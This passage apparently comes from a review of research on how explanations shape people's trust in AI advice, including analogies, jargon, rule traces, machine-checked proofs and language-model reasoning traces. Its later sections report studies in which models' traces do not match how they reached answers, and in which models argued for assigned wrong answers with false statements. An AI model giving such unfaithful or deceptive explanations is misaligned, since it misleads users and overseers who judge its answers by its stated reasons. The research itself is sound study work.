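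It did not improve overall accuracy, which was between 62% and 65% in every group. Participants would have done better on average by copying the AI, because as a whole they could barely tell right advice from wrong. On individual images, final decisions across all five groups matched the advice about 80% of the time when it was right and 78% when it was wrong.

The analogies failed. People who saw them also saw the same plain statements as the plain-meaning group, yet they switched to correct advice only 54% of the time. Only about a quarter found the analogies helpful, compared with about half of those who could ask for one. Some said they could not connect the analogy with the medical feature, and one complained that it was "essentially saying water is wet".

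This complaint points to a weakness in the analogies. The beak analogy shows how strongly a feature indicates a diagnosis, which the word "definitely" already conveys, and it doesn't help anyone see whether a lesion has streaks. People who found the analogies more helpful also trusted the AI more, with correlations of around 0.3, but their reliance on it did not differ measurably. An analogy for a mechanism, like the slow drain, might work better because it adds information that the plain statement leaves out.

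Good analogies are also hard to produce. In an earlier stage of the research, 100 online workers wrote 600 analogies, and around a third were factually wrong. The researchers selected 37 good ones for the experiment with skin lesions, so a system that didn't select its analogies as carefully might do worse.

### Which kinds of expertise protect people

An "expert" may be someone who knows the subject, the particular problem or AI. Knowing the answer to the problem protects most directly against false trust. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who already know the answer can check an AI's output without any explanation.

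General knowledge of the subject matters less. In the experiment with skin lesions, participants who reported knowing more about skin cancer switched to the AI's advice slightly less often (a correlation of −0.175). That may reflect better judgement, but people who overestimate their knowledge would also switch less. Experienced users are not always more sceptical, either. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

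Novices seem to respond more than experts do to the mere presence of an explanation. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made loan decisions with two AI systems. The presence of an explanation influenced novices most, while experts' trust was calibrated across both systems. Novices also rated explanations more favourably than experts did in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Novices valued reassurance, while experts were more critical of missing detail. The study recommends giving experts enough technical depth to diagnose errors.

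Fan and colleagues found that people were more vulnerable to persuasive but wrong explanations if they were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI highly. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) reports that the format of false medical information affected how credible people found it, and that experience with technology did not protect them from finding false AI-generated content highly credible.

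### When professional language puts people off

Jargon can also cause distrust, because some people reject a message they cannot use. In the skin-lesion experiment, about 42% of the participants who found the explanations unhelpful said they lacked the knowledge to interpret them, which was the most common reason given. Zuboff's mill worker who asked what a number on the screen meant had a similar problem. Such people may reject good advice, and a plain statement of what the terms imply could help them.

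Others understand the words but dislike what they suggest about the speaker. This may be why Zimmermann and Jucks's readers thought the experts who used jargon were more competent but less benevolent. An expert who uses Latin terms with the public may seem not to care whether they understand. A patient could likewise conclude that the dosing aid is capable but serves the hospital rather than her.

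Resemblance to an expert can also reduce trust among people who distrust the experts. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical participants rated the human nurse as slightly less benevolent (a correlation of −0.13) but the "AI nurse" as slightly more competent (0.18). Scepticism had no clear relationship with ratings of ChatGPT's competence. The researchers suggest that sceptics may see AI as more impartial than medical institutions and as something they control. The results were exploratory, and even the larger correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

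Plain language won't please everyone either. Zimmermann and Jucks cite a study in which 77 of 250 patients preferred a doctor-centred style of communication, which focuses more on the medical facts than on the patient's feelings.

### When conditions no longer fit the category

Trust based on a category can collapse when conditions become abnormal, even if the category was reasonable. Lee and See cite an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan in which binding contracts defined people's roles. When the researchers removed the contracts, trust fell substantially. The participants had apparently trusted the contracts more than each other. The experiment involved only people, and Lee and See say only that similar effects "may occur" with automation.

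Suppose that clinicians think of the dosing aid as a competent pharmacist. This works well for patients with stable kidney function, because a week-old blood test result is usually close to today's. But a competent pharmacist would ask whether a dehydrated patient had recovered since her last test, so the clinicians assume that the aid checks for this too, when it does not.

When clinicians discover the mistake, they may decide that the aid is nothing like a pharmacist and stop using it, even for the stable patients it handles well. Their overtrust would then turn into distrust, although the aid had not changed. A clinician who knew that the aid applies a fixed rule to the latest value on file would have a reason to doubt it for unstable patients and keep using it for stable ones.

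Users can't detect a drop in a system's performance from its professional wording if the wording stays the same. The melanoma system in Chanda and colleagues' 2025 experiment had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the developers' internal test images but 76.9% on an external set. It draws on the same list of dermatological features for both sets, so a doctor who trusts it because of its vocabulary would have no reason to trust it less on the external images, where it makes more mistakes.

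## Reasoning explanations and trust based on understanding

A reasoning explanation sets out the grounds, rules or steps that lead from input to output, and it mainly supports Lee and See's analytic route to trust. The melanoma system used the same vocabulary on the images where it made more mistakes. An explanation of its reasoning might have revealed more, because the grounds for a wrong output sometimes look wrong too. A clinician who follows the steps can object to a particular one. But she may accept the reasoning without following it, or follow it correctly and still be unable to tell that the answer is wrong.

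### The main forms

The dosing aid works by a fixed rule. Suppose its makers also sell a version that learned from hospital records and has no rule to show. Between them, the two versions could explain the half dose in several ways:

| Form | Example | What a clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | "Kidneys clear this drug: yes. eGFR below 30: yes (28). Apply rule: half the usual dose." | Each step and each value |
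| Feature contributions | "Usual dose: 100 mg. Kidney function: −40 mg. Age: −15 mg. Weight: +5 mg. Recommended: 50 mg." | Whether each contribution looks reasonable |
| Similar cases | "Of the 20 past patients most like this one, 17 did well on half the dose." | Whether those patients really resemble this one |
| Counterfactual | "If the eGFR were 30 or more, the recommendation would be the full dose." | Whether the condition is met |

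The counterfactual is especially useful to a clinician who has seen this morning's result of 61, because it shows which dose the aid would have recommended using that result. The list of contributions in this example shows that kidney function mattered most but omits the value of 28, so she can't see that it is out of date. Such lists may also be unfaithful to the model, because designers often explain complex models with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which only estimate each feature's contribution to a prediction.

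Researchers also classify explanations by the kind of argument they make:

- In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. "Patients with an eGFR below 30 need half the dose. Hers is 28. So she needs half."
- An inductive argument generalizes from cases. "Most patients with an eGFR this low did well on half the dose, so she probably will."
- An abductive argument infers whatever would best explain the observations. "Her eGFR is low and she is passing little urine. Kidney disease would explain both, so she probably has it and needs a smaller dose."

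In the dosing case, each of these arguments fails for a different reason. The deductive argument has a false premise, because the patient's eGFR is no longer 28. The inductive argument relies on a comparison with patients whose kidneys, unlike hers, stayed weak. The abductive argument leaves out dehydration, which would also explain both signs, and she has since recovered from it.

### Understanding the system and understanding the output

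A clinician understands the dosing aid if she can predict what it will do, for example that it will halve the dose at an eGFR of 25 but not at 35. She understands a particular output if she knows what it is based on and can judge whether it is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a paper on explanations from language models, makes a similar distinction between two tests. Simulatability measures whether explanations help people predict how a model will behave when its inputs change, and verifiability measures whether a justification helps them judge if a given answer is correct.

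A person may be able to predict what an aid will recommend but not recognize when the recommendation is wrong, or the reverse. A clinician who knows the aid's rule but has not seen the new blood result can predict the recommendation perfectly and will still miss the mistake. A pharmacist who has just seen the new result of 61 can tell that half a dose is too little, even without knowing how the aid works.

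People can also feel that they understand even when they would fail both tests. A questionnaire item such as "I understand how the model works" measures only the feeling of understanding.

### Comparing arguments and formats

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) compared deductive, inductive and abductive explanations in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*. They asked 659 people to recognize handwritten digits and 665 to classify the sentiment of reviews. Each participant saw the AI's predictions with one style of explanation or with none. They also varied whether the prediction was right, how uncertain the AI was and how hard people found the item.

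Inductive explanations led people to over-rely on the AI in both the digit task and the review task, and they were the most persuasive style even when the AI was wrong. The effects of the other two styles depended on the task and on how uncertain the AI was, so neither was reliably better. In both tasks, people decided mainly by looking at the digit or review itself, and they were usually overconfident, especially in the review task.

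Inductive explanations mislead possibly because a program can choose examples that fit its answer. If it misreads an untidy 4 as a 9, it can show several untidy 9s that resemble the 4, but the user also needs to see the untidy 4s that resemble it just as closely. Cau and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kenny and colleagues in which examples made an AI's wrong predictions seem less wrong to users.

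In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues gave 41 medical practitioners clinical scenarios with four classes of explanation, then interviewed them. The practitioners thought the classes differed in how much they helped to calibrate trust. They also cared whether the design suited the constraints and scope of their jobs. These are opinions about calibration, and a doctor who finds an explanation helpful may still accept wrong advice. But the point about job constraints is plausible, since a doctor with two minutes per patient is unlikely to read a fifteen-step trace.

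The format of an explanation may matter less than its content. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted an imaginary egg-cooking machine to produce a soft-boiled egg. An optimization program recommended settings, such as the egg's mass and starting temperature, and used a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text to explain which ones were worth adjusting. The three formats had similar effects. Each raised the success rate, reduced the number of attempts needed, and improved comprehension and confidence without making the task feel more demanding.

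This is good evidence that explanations can help people do a task, but we can learn little from it about calibration. Chakraborty and colleagues measured performance, understanding, trust and effort, but did not separate how people accepted right advice from how they accepted wrong advice. Participants also got feedback after every attempt, so they could quickly correct a bad setting, whereas a clinician may not find out for days that a dose was too low.

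*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations that differed in content as well as format. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews and found that they look for cues such as personal detail and a coherent story. A language model then wrote explanations based on these cues. In a comparison with 166 people, these explanations did better than highlighting the words that most influenced the classifier on measures including understandability, perceived trust and persuasiveness.

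However, the reasons that make sense to users may not be the ones the classifier used. Naveed and colleagues treat an explanation as an account good enough for the user's purposes, and care less about whether it accurately describes the model. Jacovi and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which trust is warranted only if users understand the model's true reasoning. An explanation built around users' own cues will probably seem sound to them even when the model reached its answer another way.

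### Feeling that one understands

People can trust a prediction more when they feel they understand it, whether or not their understanding is accurate. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts explaining AI predictions, such as those about credit risk and heart attacks. Participants saw each chart once alone and once with an explanatory text written by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust in the prediction by 0.26.

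The increase in perceived understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust (0.24 of the 0.26 points). This fits the analytic route, but Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants had understood anything. They acknowledge that the texts may have improved understanding or only created an illusion of it. A generally good impression of the page could also have raised ratings of both understanding and trust.

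The texts also did more than explain the charts, because the researchers had instructed the language model to mention improvements in accuracy where it had the figures. For a chart about faulty circuit boards, the text reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This evidence about performance can increase a reader's trust even if they still don't understand the chart. The same chart also had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points.

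Participants spent only about 5% longer on a page when it included a text, and that difference could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time interpreting the chart, or many of them may have skimmed the text. Gains were largest among people who rarely used tools for explaining AI, who are probably the least able to notice when a text misdescribes a chart.

### Explanations without content

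People sometimes respond to an explanation that tells them nothing. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. The researcher gave no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
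|---|---|---|---|
| To copy 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| To copy 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one for the small favour but had no effect for the larger one, which suggests that people pay more attention to reasons when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried a similar idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, and saw real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference, so it shows that the effect is plausible but not how large it is. Liao and Sundar's explainability heuristic, which does not depend on an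 explanation's content, would produce the same result.

An empty explanation is also a useful control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If Truss and colleagues had included a text of the same length with no information about the chart, they could have seen how much of the extra trust came from the real explanation's content.

### Explanations beside wrong answers

Several early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But in those experiments the AI alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the two together, so an acceptance shift could explain the gains. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used an AI about as accurate as the participants, on tasks that included classifying the sentiment of text and answering logic questions.

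People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. Instead, they produced an acceptance shift, making people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The paper's summary ends with the question of whether explanations can be developed that encourage appropriate trust.

Later experiments, including some with language models, have found the same pattern. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large 2025 experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Since Bansal and colleagues' work, researchers have also found conditions in which explanations help people reject wrong answers, and have proposed reasons why these conditions are uncommon.

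### Verifying an answer without working it out

Fok and Weld (2023), who both worked on the 2021 experiments, propose one such reason in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. The explanation has to make verifying the answer easier than working it out, since otherwise the person might as well do the task alone.

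In their main example, a program reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the report or solve the maze. If the program draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept the path if it is valid, and otherwise solve the maze themselves.

Someone who can do this perfectly benefits even from a poor AI. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the person, working alone, with probability *h*, their joint accuracy is:

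*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

Fok and Weld use an AI that is right 10% of the time. With its help, someone who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and someone who is right half the time alone reaches 55%. The formula assumes that checks never fail and that the AI does not do better on the questions the person finds easy. It also leaves out the time that checking takes.

They compare the maze to NP-complete problems, whose solutions are quick to check but can take impractically long to find by any known method. For example, it can be very hard to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but a person can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

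Most explanations in AI research do not allow this kind of check. Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words "the special effects wowed me". Those words are positive, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. By contrast, if an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Both explanations highlight text, so the format does not determine whether a user can check the answer.

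An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. A user who notices the bad reasoning may reject the correct answer, and one who doesn't reject it still has to solve the problem from scratch. For some tasks, no explanation could let the user verify the answer in advance. For example, two people with identical loan applications may get the same prediction, but one may repay the loan while the other defaults.

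As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of task and explanation from published studies. By their judgement, the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. They also did so in three of the other 24, but there the explanations may have contributed nothing, because people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, and the studies differ in many other ways.

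Their use of "only" is easier to defend if verification comes in degrees, as they say it does. For example, a path that covers 90% of the maze still saves most of the work. A note that a laboratory value is recent is some evidence that a dose is right, even though it doesn't verify the dose.

Their argument also makes faithfulness less important for a single decision. If a program guessed the exit and drew a path to it afterwards, the path would misdescribe how the program reached its answer, but a person could check it just as easily. Jacovi and colleagues' stricter condition matters more when someone is deciding whether to trust a system in future cases, because a valid path through this maze doesn't show how the program will do on the next maze. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations can help people learn a system's abilities over time and help developers find faults.

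### When checking is worth the effort

Even when people can check an AI's answer, they may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice between relying on the AI, doing the task alone and checking the AI's answer, each of which has benefits and drawbacks. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the most attractive option.

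To illustrate the account with invented figures, suppose a right answer is worth 20 points and the AI is right 80% of the time, so relying on it is worth 16 points on average. Solving an easy maze takes 1 point of effort and solving a hard one takes 6. Following a highlighted path takes 1 point, and following written directions ("left, up, right, up") takes 4. If the path is wrong, the person then has to solve the maze as well.

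| Situation | Rely on the AI | Solve alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 16 | **19** | 18.8 |
| Hard maze, no explanation | **16** | 14 | – |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 16 | 14 | **17.8** |
| Hard maze, written directions | **16** | 14 | 14.8 |
| Hard maze, no explanation, reward doubled | 32 | **34** | – |

The highlighted path does not reduce over-reliance in the easy maze, because people are already better off solving that maze themselves. In the hard maze, it makes checking the AI's answer the best choice. Written directions contain the same information but take too much effort to follow, so people can be expected to rely on the AI again. Doubling the reward makes it worthwhile to solve the hard maze without the AI.

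Vasconcelos and colleagues tested predictions like these in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In the first study, people who got no explanation over-relied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Explanations that highlighted the AI's path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but they reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. They also increased overall accuracy in those mazes, so people weren't just rejecting more of the AI's answers regardless of whether they were right.

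The other studies also supported the account. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to understand, and people over-relied less when they could earn more money for right answers. In the final study, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand or the mazes were harder. This evidence counts against the view that people are simply too lazy or too biased to use explanations.

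But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, and participants needed no special knowledge to recognize a wall. The dosing aid's rule trace contains no visible mistake, so a clinician who has only the trace could study it for an hour without finding anything wrong.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied a different kind of difficulty and found nearly the opposite result. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as physician or surgeon. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that most influenced it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. Partly because of the experiment with empty explanations, they expected the highlights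 to increase over-reliance on hard decisions and have no effect on easy ones.

Instead, the highlights made people less likely to agree with wrong predictions on easy biographies. This benefit shrank as the decisions became harder and disappeared for the hardest ones. The evidence is not strong, because the change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with wrong predictions (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). With or without highlights, people also chose the AI's wrong answer more often than they did when working without the AI.

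The two experiments are consistent because a task that takes more effort isn't necessarily more ambiguous. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one correct exit, and people can verify a path without already knowing the answer. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but two professions seem plausible and the highlights don't show which is right. The title of the study by Zhang and colleagues therefore fits biographies better than mazes. Many medical decisions are probably more like the biographies. A doctor who can't decide what an ambiguous scan shows has little to compare the AI's reasons with.

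### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

A machine-checked proof states a claim, its premises and every step of the argument in a formal language. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by permitted rules. The proof may be thousands of lines long, but the user can rely on it without reading it as long as she trusts the checker, which can be small enough for experts to examine closely.

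| Explanation | What the user does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maze path | Follows the line, looking for walls | If the path is wrong, whether another route exists |
| Feature-weight chart | Judges whether the weights look sensible | Whether the answer is right |
| Machine-checked proof | Runs the checker, then reads the premises and the claim | Whether the premises are true and the claim is the right one |

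Of the three, a proof best shows that each step of an argument follows, but a valid argument can start from a false premise. The dosing aid's developers could prove that it recommends half the usual dose whenever the recorded eGFR is below 30. The proof would be correct and would apply to this patient, but the patient would still get the wrong dose because the recorded value of 28 is from last week and is no longer accurate. A proof about the program cannot show whether a recorded value is still accurate.

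The claim may also fail to capture what the user cares about. Suppose the developers prove that the aid never recommends more than the usual dose. A program that always recommended no drug would also satisfy this claim. A better claim would also rule out doses that are too low, but to write it the developers need medical knowledge about what is too low for each patient, which the proof checker can't provide.

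A user therefore has much less to check, but the remaining checks require knowledge of the subject. Fok and Weld draw on research on group problem solving, which found that members who can't find a solution need enough knowledge to recognize one. Almost everyone knows enough to recognize the solution to a maze, but a user given a proof about dosing has to understand the formal claim or rely on someone's plain-language summary, which the proof checker does not check. A patient who reads only that the aid is "mathematically proved safe" is trusting a sign of expertise, and would trust it just as much if the developers had proved the wrong claim.

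## Explanations written by language models

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it, can produce phrases as reassuring as "mathematically proved safe" on almost any subject, and can add kind words and a chain of reasons. Suppose the dosing aid used one to explain its recommendation:

"You're right to be careful with her kidneys. Her eGFR of 28 indicates that they are filtering much less than normal. The kidneys remove most of this drug, so the usual dose would build up in her blood. I'd give half."

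The opening reassurance is a social cue, "renal clearance" is domain language, and the point about the drug building up is reasoning. The message can therefore appeal to the affective, analogical and analytic routes at once, and a clinician who accepts it may not know which of the three she responded to.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) argues that users who lack time or expertise rely on superficial signs of quality, such as fluency. But a language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones.

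### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

Some language models generate a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. Users may see the trace itself, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model wrote after the answer was already fixed. For the dosing case, the three might look like this:

| Text | When a model writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the answer | "eGFR 28, under 30, so half dose. Wait, the notes mention dehydration last week. Could the 28 be too low? No newer result on file. Go with half." |
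| Summary of the trace | After the trace | "The patient's eGFR of 28 is below the threshold of 30, so half the usual dose is appropriate." |
| After-the-fact explanation | After the answer | "Half the usual dose is correct because reduced kidney function slows the removal of the drug." |

In this invented example, the trace contains a doubt that might prompt a clinician to look for this morning's result. The summary omits the doubt because it didn't change the conclusion. The after-the-fact explanation never included the doubt because the model started from the answer and had only to produce supporting reasons.

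Users often can't tell whether they are reading a model's trace, a summary of it, or an explanation written afterward. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of their models' traces, and some of the commentary may be after-the-fact explanation.

### Why none of these texts has to be faithful

A trace can affect the answer, because the model uses it as input when generating the answer. But the trace does not record the calculations inside the model that produced it, and the model may use information that the trace never mentions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites two papers from 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* and *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful*, as evidence that models do not always follow their traces. It also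 cites research in which the correctness of traces was only loosely related to that of answers, and in which models reached correct answers after traces that were meaningless to readers.

A summary can misdescribe the trace as well as inherit its faults. An after-the-fact explanation has an even weaker connection to the original answer. To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 yes-or-no and either-or questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It justified both. The explanations evidently depended on the answer in the request, so they could not reliably show which answer the model would have chosen or why.

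More recent models also argue for whichever side they are assigned. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, instructed GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to defend particular answers in conversations with people. The models made false statements in 94% of conversations when the assigned answer was wrong and in 7% when it was right. The researchers note that the models could answer the questions correctly without those instructions.

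Many users nevertheless take such text as an account of how the system worked. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people using ChatGPT, and nine treated its responses as at least somewhat faithful explanations of how it had reached its answers. Some pointed to the step-by-step format and others to the citations. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

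### Five ways to present an exam answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared traces, summaries and after-the-fact explanations. The researchers gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE-Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each person saw an AI's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

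The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, although the published percentages for two of them, the answer alone and the two-sided explanation, fit 24 people better. Participants saw one of the following:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the full trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had solved the problems
- the answer and a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 argued after the fact that the answer was right
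- the answer and a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

False trust is again the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
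| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The paper reports some of these figures more than once, and the values differ by up to 1.4 percentage points. For example, it gives recall with traces as 76.0% in one place and 75.0% in another. The differences are too small to change the pattern.

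### What the exam experiment supports

People who saw a trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. This result doesn't fit the abstract, which calls traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative" because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. That description fits the one-sided explanation somewhat better, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, though it also raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

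The paper also states that traces and after-the-fact explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation, and that only the two-sided version reduced it. But in the published figures, all four kinds of explanation reduced false trust, which was highest among people who saw the answer alone. The researchers attribute this to people's limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave some help.

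Traces and two-sided explanations led to the same accuracy by different means. Calculating sensitivity and criterion from the pooled acceptance rates shows how:

| What people saw | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.54 | −0.19 |

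By this measure, people told correct answers from incorrect ones about equally well with a trace and with a two-sided explanation. However, a trace also made them more willing to accept answers in general, while a two-sided explanation did not change their overall willingness compared with no explanation.

An example in the paper suggests why the two-sided version did not help more. The AI had evaluated an integral correctly, and the reasons it "might be incorrect" were possible slips, such as forgetting a factor of one half, that the solution did not contain. A model that can list possible slips for any answer may make readers more careful without helping them decide which answers to doubt.

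The statistical tests leave much of this uncertain. The researchers used regression models that allow for differences between people and between problems, and compared every other condition with the two-sided explanation. Two of the 12 comparisons involving people's judgements were statistically significant. People judged answers more accurately with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). Traces and two-sided explanations did not differ detectably in accuracy (p = 0.933) or in how many wrong answers people accepted (p = 0.139).

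None of the tests compared traces, summaries or one-sided explanations with the answer alone, so the claim that traces increase acceptance rests on the raw percentages. A rough calculation that treats every response as independent gives p = 0.03 for the increase in right answers accepted with a trace, but each person gave several of those responses, so the evidence is weaker than this value suggests. The advantage of two-sided explanations over the answer alone was statistically significant, but it looks less secure in the raw figures, where the difference in accuracy was 7.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 17.0).

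The results also depended on how familiar people were with a problem. On problems that people said they could not solve, traces led to slightly higher accuracy than two-sided explanations (58.9% against 56.7%) and less false trust. On problems that people thought they might solve given more time, two-sided explanations did slightly better. The paper recommends two-sided explanations for people who can't solve a problem themselves, but the differences are too small to give much support to either choice.

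People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. Yet the one-sided explanation came from a model that had played no part in finding the answer.

People also accepted more answers when they found the trace helpful (87%) than when they did not (36%), but they judged answers more accurately when they found it unhelpful (66.7% against 55.8%). A confusing trace may sometimes be a sign that the model had trouble with the problem. If so, a tidy summary would hide that sign. This could explain why people who saw summaries had lower sensitivity, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

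### If the system is rarely wrong

The researchers made half the answers wrong because, with a nearly perfect AI, users who trust everything are usually right and every explanation looks successful. Having many wrong answers makes it easier to study whether users can tell them from right ones, but the accuracy and false-trust figures apply only to a system that is wrong half the time.

The acceptance rates can be used to estimate what would happen with a system that is right 95% of the time. For every 1,000 answers, 950 would be right and 50 wrong:

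| What people see | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy of judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 27 | 376 | 60% | 4.5% |
| Reasoning trace | 27 | 238 | 74% | 3.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 26 | 323 | 65% | 3.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 29 | 247 | 72% | 4.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 23 | 307 | 67% | 3.5% |

If 95% of the answers were right, traces and two-sided explanations would no longer be tied. Compared with traces, two-sided explanations would keep people from accepting about 3.6 wrong answers but make them reject about 69 right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did roughly 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could be true of some drug doses but probably isn't true of trivia. People who accepted every answer would be right far more often than people in any of the conditions.

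These figures hold only if people would accept the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers from the better system, and they probably wouldn't. After dozens of right answers in a row, many users would stop reading the explanations and accept more answers, including the few wrong ones. Those errors might also be harder to notice. The experiment gives no evidence about either effect, because each person saw only eight answers and half of them were wrong.

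### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering each question, they saw a response from "Theta", a fictional assistant. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources. They used ChatGPT-4o to write the explanations and took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine, in mid-2024. Theta was wrong half the time, but participants did not know that and got no feedback.

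| Response included | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

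Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. The one-sided explanations in the exam experiment, which models also wrote to justify a given answer, had similar effects. People also could not tell good justifications from bad ones, rating them 5.52 on a seven-point scale when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

Sources were more useful. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. But adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, reversing most of that drop.

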